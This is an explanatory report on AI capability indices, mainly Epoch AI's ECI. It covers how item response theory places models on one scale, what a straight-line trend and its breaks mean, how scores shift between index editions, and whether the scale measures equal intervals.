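# AI capability indices that rise in a straight line: progress, measurement artefact, and what a break in the trend means

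## The straight line and the question it raises

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many different tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Since late 2024 the best ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate, so the leading models lie close to a straight line when their scores are plotted against their release dates. The reason the line is straight affects whether it is sound to extend the line into next year, and whether a model that lands well above it is evidence that progress has sped up.

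### Why one test does not suffice

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of correct answers. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability, because models below that range get almost everything wrong and models above it get almost everything right. For example, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

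A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. GSM8K was saturated by 2024. In September of that year, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91% on it, one point behind GPT-4. But on the ECI, which also includes other tests, the Alibaba model was about six points behind GPT-4.

Scores on harder tests have also climbed towards the maximum. On OTIS Mock AIME, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% in June 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 73% six months later and GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025. Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own collection of very difficult mathematics problems, took a little longer to rise. GPT-5 solved at most 27% of the first three tiers, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 87% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On the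 fourth and hardest tier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 32% for that OpenAI model from December 2025 and 100% for the best model so far. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years.

So none of these tests covers the whole distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5. An analyst who had only OTIS Mock AIME would see almost no progress up to the middle of 2024, then a leap, then almost none again, and much of that pattern would come from the difficulty of the problems. Combining tests solves this. If enough models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, a statistician can estimate how much harder the second is and then place all the models on one scale, even those with no test in common.

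### Three measures of capability

The ECI does this on a large scale. In mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from models that have results on several of them, using a statistical model that estimates capability and difficulty together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 160 is therefore meaningful only in relation to other models' scores. Like an IQ score, the ECI is meant to capture a broad ability, so a single score can hide differences between areas. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that the OpenAI model scored 166 in general, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering.

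Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that also gives each model one number but uses fewer tests than the ECI. In June 2026 the index had ten benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9, with the highest score on five of the ten (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That score describes the product people use more than a single model, because Anthropic's service can pass messages it flags as risky to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did so in about 8% of the tasks. The index has no fixed relation to the ECI, so its 64.9 can't be compared with an ECI score of 162.5.

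METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes for those tasks, and it may fail at some tasks that a person would finish quickly. A time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score, and it offers a partial check on the ECI.

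### The line

Epoch AI published a table of scores in September 2026 and fitted a straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024. A record-setting model is one that scored higher on release than every model before it. The table below lists six record-setting models from Epoch's table. The last two columns, calculated here from Epoch's figures, show the line's value on each release date and how far the model's score was from it.

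| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | Line on that date | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | before the line begins | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | before the line begins | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
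| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

The line's slope, the number of points it rises in a given time, is about 14 points a year. A model's residual is its score minus the line's value on its release date, so it is positive if the model lies above the line and negative if it lies below. Epoch fitted the line to thirteen models, and the fit is close, with an average distance of less than one point. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, is furthest from the line, at a little over two points below it. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5's score, from 159.3 to 165.8, is wider than any of these residuals, so a good part of the scatter may be measurement error.

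The starting date matters because the straight line covers less than two years of frequent releases, and the longer history contains at least one change of pace, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. The record had hardly moved in GPT-4's first year, and Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead from then on, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch fits a separate trend to models without this feature, which rises 6 points a year.

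GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September 2026, was also close to the line. Lee gave it 166, when the line was at about 165.3. The next record was further above the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored 174. Epoch's line for that week was at 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, the range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times in ten if the trend holds.

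The subtraction that gives a residual of six points, which would be nearly three times the largest in the fit, mixes two versions of the index. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026) justifies the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* on the grounds that it gives better estimates of uncertainty. Astra scores 169 in the November figures, three points above Lee's value. Comparing the two models on the newer scale is safer. Fable 5.2 is five points ahead of Astra after just under ten weeks, in which a slope of 14 points a year would add about 2.6. Bogaart and colleagues call the result above trend and add that it is "just one data point".

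### What a point off the line can turn into

They are cautious for a simple arithmetical reason, which can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose the line stands at 160 on 1 January and rises 14 points a year, or 3.5 a quarter. On 1 April the line is at 163.5 and a new model scores 167, so its residual is +3.5. The columns below show the best new model of each quarter in three possible sequels.

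| Date | Old line | The model was a stray | Level shift | Slope doubles on 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 1 April | 163.5 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 1 July | 167 | 167 | 170.5 | 174 |
| 1 October | 170.5 | 170.5 | 174 | 181 |
| 1 January | 174 | 174 | 177.5 | 188 |

After a stray, the next models return to the old line, and the only visible effect is that there is no new record in July. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope resumes, so every later residual is +3.5. With a change of slope, the index now gains 28 points a year, so the residuals keep growing, to +7, +10.5 and +14.

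On 1 April all three columns show 167, so that score alone cannot distinguish them. By the following January they are up to 14 points apart, which is a year's progress at the old rate. After a level shift, every later score arrives early by a fixed amount of time, three months in this example. After a change of slope, the old forecast's error grows each quarter. A "break in the trend" can mean either, and the two require very different forecasts.

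### What could make the line straight

The most direct reading is that the line is straight because progress is steady. Developers use more computing power and better methods every year, the models improve at an even pace, and the index records it. The thirteen models in Epoch's fit come from three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which release on their own schedules, yet all lie within about two points of one line. Growth in METR's time horizon, a different kind of measure, also sped up in October 2024, by 40% on Epoch's estimate.

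Even if all these scores are correct, whether they form a straight line depends on the unit. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rule still held, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold rise every year. Two accurate plots of the same models would then show constant progress in ECI points and a steepening curve in hours.

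The choice of tests may matter too. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are not yet saturated, so the mix gets harder as models improve, and the size of a step at the top of the index depends on which hard tests are in use at the time. Epoch's fitted curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score taken literally would imply unlimited capability, and someone has to decide where to cap it. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the revised index depends on this decision. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks or publish their most flattering results. Epoch acknowledges both problems and runs its own tests to reduce the second.

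Release dates also affect the trend, because companies choose when to release their models and the line is fitted only to those that set records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, scored about two points below the line but didn't affect it, because neither beat Fable 5.

The straight line seems most likely to reflect both real progress and the way the index is built, though the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. The models almost certainly improved, because no choice of scale turns 1% on a mathematics test into 91% without a better model. It is much less certain that they improved at a constant rate, since a change in the tests or the scale could make an uneven rise look steady or a steady rise look uneven.

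How much we can learn from a break depends on these proportions. If the line is straight because steady inputs produce steady gains, a lasting change of slope is important because it means the inputs or their effect have changed. If the benchmark mix and the timing of releases account for most of the straightness, a break may only mean that Epoch added a hard test or that a company held a model back for two months. In that case, an unbroken line would also offer little reassurance, because the index could stay straight while the models improved faster.

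In November 2026, the same issue of Epoch's newsletter reported a new scoring method and a five-point record. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the new method shifted scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but individual models moved by different amounts. Astra moved by three points, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 150.0 in the September table to 152, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. Shifts of two or three points are as large as most of the residuals an analyst would use to try to detect a break in the trend.

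## How scores on many benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI estimates the ECI scores of all models together, from every benchmark result it holds. A change in the data or the method can therefore move any model's score by two or three points, even if nobody tests that model again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method the public index used until the revision of November 2026.

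### The formula

The method adapts item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty together on one scale. Item response theory normally starts from right and wrong answers to single questions. For many benchmarks Ho and colleagues had only the overall score, so they treat each benchmark as if it were one large question with partial credit. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

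score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, one number that applies to every benchmark.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, here the share of the maximum score.

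When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A model far below the difficulty scores close to 0%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Epoch AI compares this with chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do.

A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from solving few of them to solving most, so the curve is steep. The score climbs more slowly when tasks range from easy to very hard, and the benchmark can then distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

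The formula can also be solved for capability. A model that scores s on a benchmark of known difficulty D and slope α has capability C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where ln is the natural logarithm.

### Placing models that never took the same test

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is set at 0. Model P scores 73% on A and 27% on B. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so P's capability is one unit above A's difficulty, which puts it at 1. The natural logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, so P's capability is one unit below B's difficulty, which must therefore be 2.

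Two other models took only one test each.

| Model | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 2) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Q | not tested | 62% | 2.5 |
| R | 88% | not tested | 2.0 |

Q's 62% on B puts it 0.49 above that test's difficulty, at about 2.5. R's 88% on A puts it at 2.0. R has the higher percentage, but Q is half a unit ahead because it took the harder test. The formula also predicts the two missing results, about 92% for Q on A and 50% for R on B. Running those tests would check whether the comparison was sound.

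Everything here depends on P, the only link between the two benchmarks. Suppose P had seen some of A's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 62% on it. With that score, B's difficulty would be 1.5, Q would drop to 2.0, and its lead over R would disappear, although nobody made a mistake in testing Q or R. The real index has many models linking its benchmarks, so a single bad score does less harm.

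The Rasch model is the simplest version of this approach and gives every test the same slope. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, shows that in a Rasch model the difficulty cancels out when you compare two test-takers' odds of success. An analyst can then estimate ability from any subset of questions whose difficulty is known, if the model fits the data. In the ECI the slopes differ, so they also affect the comparison. If B had a slope of 2 and the same difficulty, Q's score of 62% would imply an ability of 2.24 instead of 2.5.

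Scores near the maximum are much less informative. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimated capability by 0.04, while going from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.42. One lucky answer can therefore shift the estimate ten times as much near the top as it would near 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to an ECI of 176 ± 4.

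### Estimating everything at once

In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the capabilities. They used 1,324 scores from Epoch's database, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven per model. Coverage is uneven because Epoch prioritizes testing the leading models, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

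Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. Others come from outside sources, where the instructions and tools given to the models often vary. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This probably favours models tested in many ways, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer compares the scores these values predict with the real scores, then adjusts the values until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. This least-squares fit takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues also add regularisation, a penalty on large values, with a strength of 0.1. The penalty keeps the estimate finite for a model with perfect scores on all its tests.

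Fitting all the benchmarks together reduces the problem of saturated tests. On the flat part of the curve, even a large change in capability hardly alters the predicted score, so a strong model's result on grade-school arithmetic has little effect on its estimated capability. But it is hard to estimate where the curve rises for a very hard benchmark if no model has done well on it yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

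Even perfect data would not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. In the example above, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Halving them all and doubling the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. P would be at 0.5 and B at 1 with a slope of 2, and P's predicted score on B would still be 27%.

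Ho and colleagues fix the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes to estimate, or 253 values in all. Using a different benchmark as the reference made very little difference to the results.

The choice of benchmarks had a larger effect. In the full data, the record-setting models gained 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median gain was almost the same, 0.54, but the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.43 to 0.64, so a different selection of benchmarks could plausibly have made progress look about a fifth slower or a sixth faster.

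### From the paper's units to ECI points

In the paper's units Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI puts them at 130 and 150, so 0.84 units equal 20 points, and one unit is worth about 23.8 points:

ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

A gain of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year. The conversion only stretches and shifts the scale, so it doesn't change whether a trend is straight or curved. But a point may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals.

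The two reference models, from 2024 and 2025, affect how fast the index rises because they are always set 20 points apart. Suppose new results reduced the raw gap between them from 0.84 to 0.80 units and changed nothing else. The frontier would still gain 0.55 units a year, but the index would rise by 13.8 points a year instead of 13.1, making progress look 5% faster.

### What it means that dates are not an input

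The formula includes neither a model's release date nor the computing power used to train it. Ho and colleagues stress that the scores of record-setting models nevertheless rise in a straight line.

The fit ignores release dates, so the straight line can't come from an assumption of steady progress built into the method. Shuffling all the dates in Epoch's database would leave every capability unchanged. The fit also ignores how much a model cost to train. Researchers can therefore compare the index with time or with computing power without circular reasoning.

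Time may still affect the scores through the data. Companies mostly tested their 2023 models on the benchmarks of the time and their 2026 models on newer, harder ones. The measured distance between a 2023 model and a 2026 model therefore depends on a chain of models in between, each linking one group of tests to the next. If several links err in the same direction, the errors add up. People who write new tests also tend to aim them at the abilities of current models. And if developers get better every year at tuning their models to popular benchmarks, that will also raise the index.

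### How well one number fits

A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than predicting the average score for every model. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 across those with more than 40. Their mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

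Misses of that size would largely cancel out over many benchmarks if they were random, but some follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

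The pattern continued in later models. According to a May 2026 summary on the *Alexander Barry* page, Epoch AI's list of work by the head of its index team, most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general score suggested, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch measures such differences with separate scores for each field. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 in mathematics means that it did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

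Greg Burnham looked for these patterns systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All the main benchmarks had positive weights in it, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the rest, which is the assumption behind the ECI.

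The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than Burnham would expect from random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very difficult mathematics. When Burnham showed a colleague the weights, the reply was "it's Claude". The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

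Burnham had to fill in many missing scores from the results of similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Two 2023 analyses mentioned in the *ADELE technical blog* differ on the number of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single general factor.

The two models that define the size of an ECI point are near opposite ends of Burnham's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among his five most Claude-like models, and GPT-5 is among the five least Claude-like. If Epoch added many tests of computer use, the raw gap between them would probably shrink. They would still be 20 points apart on the ECI scale, so the distances between other models would tend to grow.

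Burnham calls the two possible reasons why one dimension covers so much "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, models have many unrelated abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. The benchmark scores would look almost the same in both cases. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't automatically produce a model that was exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent case is right, a steady rise in the index depends on companies continuing to spend on many abilities at once.

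### What one number leaves out

If one model is better at software and another at mathematics, ranking them by a single ability makes little sense, because the order depends on the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field. Speed and price don't affect the score.

Using several numbers per model would preserve more of this information, but there is hardly enough data to estimate them. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch built a version of the index with four scales, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. They used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one, and included groups of human test-takers. The four-scale version predicted held-out scores better than a one-scale version. Some of that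 advantage may come from including humans, who generally find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many AI models are the opposite.

The researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of scales. To stabilize the results, they added two assumptions. One ranked the human groups, for instance by requiring that experts do at least as well as generalists. The other was that each new model in a family is probably better than the previous one, by an amount that grows with the time between releases. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. Strong data can override the second assumption, but the assumption still makes release dates an input to the fit. Part of any upward trend on the four scales could therefore come from that assumption.

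The ECI also treats every benchmark as one result, however many questions it has. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters as a single score, and so does a test with a few hundred. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would essentially double its weight.

For example, suppose a model scores 38% on a mathematics benchmark and 62% on a coding benchmark, both with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1.5. The least-squares estimate of its capability is 1.5, which predicts 50% on each. The coding benchmark's publisher then splits it into two parts, and the model scores 62% on both. The fit now has three scores, which average 54%. If the difficulties stay the same, the estimate rises to 1.66, an increase of almost four ECI points without any new information about the model. The effect would be smaller for a model with seven scores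 than for one with two.

Splits in real benchmarks usually have a reason. Burnham's data, for example, contain FrontierMath twice, once for the first three tiers and once for the much harder fourth. Combining the two would hide the difference in difficulty, but keeping them separate gives that kind of mathematics more influence on the index. Fitting the index to the answers to individual questions would avoid this problem. Ho and colleagues would have preferred this, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are available.

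### Why scores from different editions don't belong on one line

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a much simpler measure, a weighted average of a model's scores on a specified list of tests. It doesn't estimate how difficult each test is, so anyone can see how a result on one test affects the total. But the average depends directly on how hard the tests are, and Artificial Analysis regularly changes the list to keep it challenging.

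In January 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index with harder ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported that the best score was then 50, compared with 73 on the previous version. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in version 4.1.1 and 53 in version 4.3, though the models had not become worse in either case.

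Joining scores from different versions of an index can reverse the direction of a trend. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index, which then combined ten tests. By late July the index had nine tests, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 61 for the new Claude Opus 5. Plotting those two scores together would show a decline of almost four points, but Fable 5 scored 60 on the July version, one point below Opus 5.

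Subtracting a fixed amount from the older scores wouldn't fix this, because a new list affects some models more than others. Version 5, from October 2026, gives 60% of its weight to private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't easily train on. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public or due to be released) at 12 points, up from 3. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, modelled on the ECI, for comparing models from different years.

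The ECI handles new tests better, since it estimates their difficulty instead of averaging them in. Its scores can still change between editions, because each refit uses all the data. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even without new results for that model. A new model may change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which affects the scores of every other model tested on it. The next table converts the capabilities in Ho and colleagues' paper, which uses data up to November 2025, into ECI points and compares them with Epoch's table of September 2026.

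| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | fixed |

These differences are small compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they can greatly change estimates of progress over a few months. In July, The Decoder gave Fable 5's ECI as 161. GPT-6 Astra came out about twelve weeks after Fable 5 and scored 166 in September. Comparing those two scores gives a gain of five points, or about 21 points a year, which is 50% faster than the long-run trend. However, Epoch's September table has Fable 5 at 162.5, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points, or about 15 a year. The apparent acceleration comes almost entirely from comparing an old score for Fable 5 with a new score for GPT-6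 Astra.

To measure a trend, an analyst should therefore take all the scores from one edition, including those of the oldest models. The ECI makes this fairly easy, because each new edition re-estimates the older models' scores. Epoch AI also publishes its code, so others can repeat the fit with a different set of benchmarks and see how much the slope changes.

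## Whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability

GPT-5 scores 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, and a future model at 170 would score 20 points more than GPT-5. We can conclude that the two gains in capability are the same size only if the ECI is the right kind of scale. The claim that AI progress has been steady since late 2024 depends on the same condition.

### Three kinds of scale

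An ordinal scale records only order. A league table shows that one team is better than another but not by how much, and any other numbers in the same order would give the same information. On an interval scale, differences between values also have meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, so one rod can be twice as long as another.

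According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a statement about values on a scale is meaningful only if it stays true under every conversion the scale allows. An interval scale lets you change the zero and the unit, as when you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any conversion that keeps the order.

Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, so progress appears to accelerate, while taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so it appears to slow down. The order stays the same, so on an ordinal scale all three descriptions are equally correct. Calling progress "linear", "accelerating" or "twice as fast" compares one gain with another, which requires an interval scale, and calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale.

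Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. In its FAQ, Epoch says a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. The ECI can't be a ratio scale, because Epoch chose its zero and unit by convention. Epoch also says the slope of a trend is meaningless in itself, but it treats a relative change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

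### Where the intervals come from

Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability*, an August essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the size of a step on the ECI comes from assuming a logistic link function, the curve that converts capability into an expected score. Under this curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three.

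A different curve gives different distances for the same scores. The table below compares the logistic curve with the normal curve, which is also common in test theory, and with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The values were calculated for this report and scaled so that the step from 27% to 50% equals 1 in each column.

| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line with cut-offs |
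|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The logistic curve and the straight line nearly match in the middle but diverge towards the top. On the logistic curve, a rise from 88% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 27% to 50%, but it counts less than a third as much on the straight line.

Ho and colleagues fitted their data with both a logistic curve and a straight line. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and the two were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. In principle, more data could show which fits better. Lewis recounts that chess changed its rating system from a normal to a logistic curve because the logistic one better predicted how often weaker players beat stronger ones. But the logistic curve and the straight line differ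 most near 0% and 100%, where AI benchmark results are noisy and uninformative.

Lewis considers this a minor problem. A new curve would change details, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 is larger than the one from o3 to o3-pro, but would leave the overall picture much the same. As a check, he replaced each model's ECI with its rank. The ranks correlated with the scores at about 0.97, and the plot hardly changed.

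A tidy upward plot is weak evidence that the distances on the index are right, because ranks give a similar picture even though they contain no information about distance.

Lewis's main objection is that the ECI uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Epoch lets each benchmark have its own difficulty, which shifts the curve, and its own slope, which stretches it, but the underlying shape is fixed. Lewis sees no reason why a given rise in score should mean the same thing for every kind of test, and he finds that real benchmarks follow an S-shape only approximately, some more closely than others.

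If the shape can vary, the intervals disappear. Take three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The logistic curve predicts scores of 27%, 50% and 73%. Now replace each capability C with x = e^C, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and use a new curve:

score = x / (x + 7.4)

The predictions are again 27%, 50% and 73%. The two steps between the models were equal on the old scale, but on the new one the upper step is 2.7 times as large as the lower. The same conversion works for every benchmark, whatever its difficulty and slope. Both scales fit any set of scores equally well, so testing can't distinguish them. The only basis for excluding the second scale is the rule that each curve must be a shifted and stretched copy of one logistic curve.

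Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities), drops this rule and assumes only that scores rise with ability. The resulting scale is ordinal, so it gives the order of capabilities but not the size of the gaps between them.

### Can order alone produce an interval scale?

Length is on a ratio scale because you can lay two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. Nobody can combine the abilities of two models this way. But in 1964 Luce and Tukey showed that when two factors jointly determine a result, as the model and the test do here, the order of the results alone can be enough to establish an interval scale. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the conditions the order must meet, and the invented scores below break one of them.

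| | Test X | Test Y | Test Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 45% | 60% |

The rankings look perfectly consistent, with Model 1 best and Model 2 worst on every test, and every model scoring highest on X and lowest on Y. Suppose each score depends only on the sum of the model's capability and the test's easiness.

- Model 1 does better on Y than Model 2 does on X, so capability 1 + easiness Y is greater than capability 2 + easiness X.
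- Model 2 does better on Z than Model 3 does on Y, so capability 2 + easiness Z is greater than capability 3 + easiness Y.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms on both sides leaves capability 1 + easiness Z greater than capability 3 + easiness X. Model 1 should therefore score higher on Z than Model 3 does on X, but Model 1 scores 65% and Model 3 scores 70%. Under the assumption, no set of capabilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever the shape of the curve.

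Researchers can hardly run this check on people, because each person answers a question essentially once, so nobody observes the probability of a right answer. An AI model can answer the same question hundreds of times, so data could support or refute the claim that AI scores form an interval scale. That claim remains an assumption for human test scores.

The curve must be logistic if the scores meet the conditions and the number of right answers contains all the test's information about ability. This gives the Rasch model, in which every question's curve has the same slope.

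The theory requires benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every model. The ECI doesn't meet this requirement, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 4. A model at capability 0 scores 27% on A and almost nothing on B, while a model at capability 3 scores 88% on A and nearly 100% on B. B is therefore harder for the weaker model, but A is harder for the stronger one.

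Lewis accepts that someone might build a Rasch version of the index from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but he thinks it would still measure the wrong thing. Its unit would be a fixed change in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and the relation between those odds and, say, mathematical ability could follow almost any rising curve.

The nearest parallel in education is vertical scaling, which puts school tests for different ages on one scale. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated pupils in four successive grades whose average ability rose by 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4. Adjacent grades shared ten questions, each assumed to be equally hard in both grades. Fitting a Rasch model gave estimated gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. Linking tests in a chain can therefore measure growth accurately, at least when a Rasch model generated the data.

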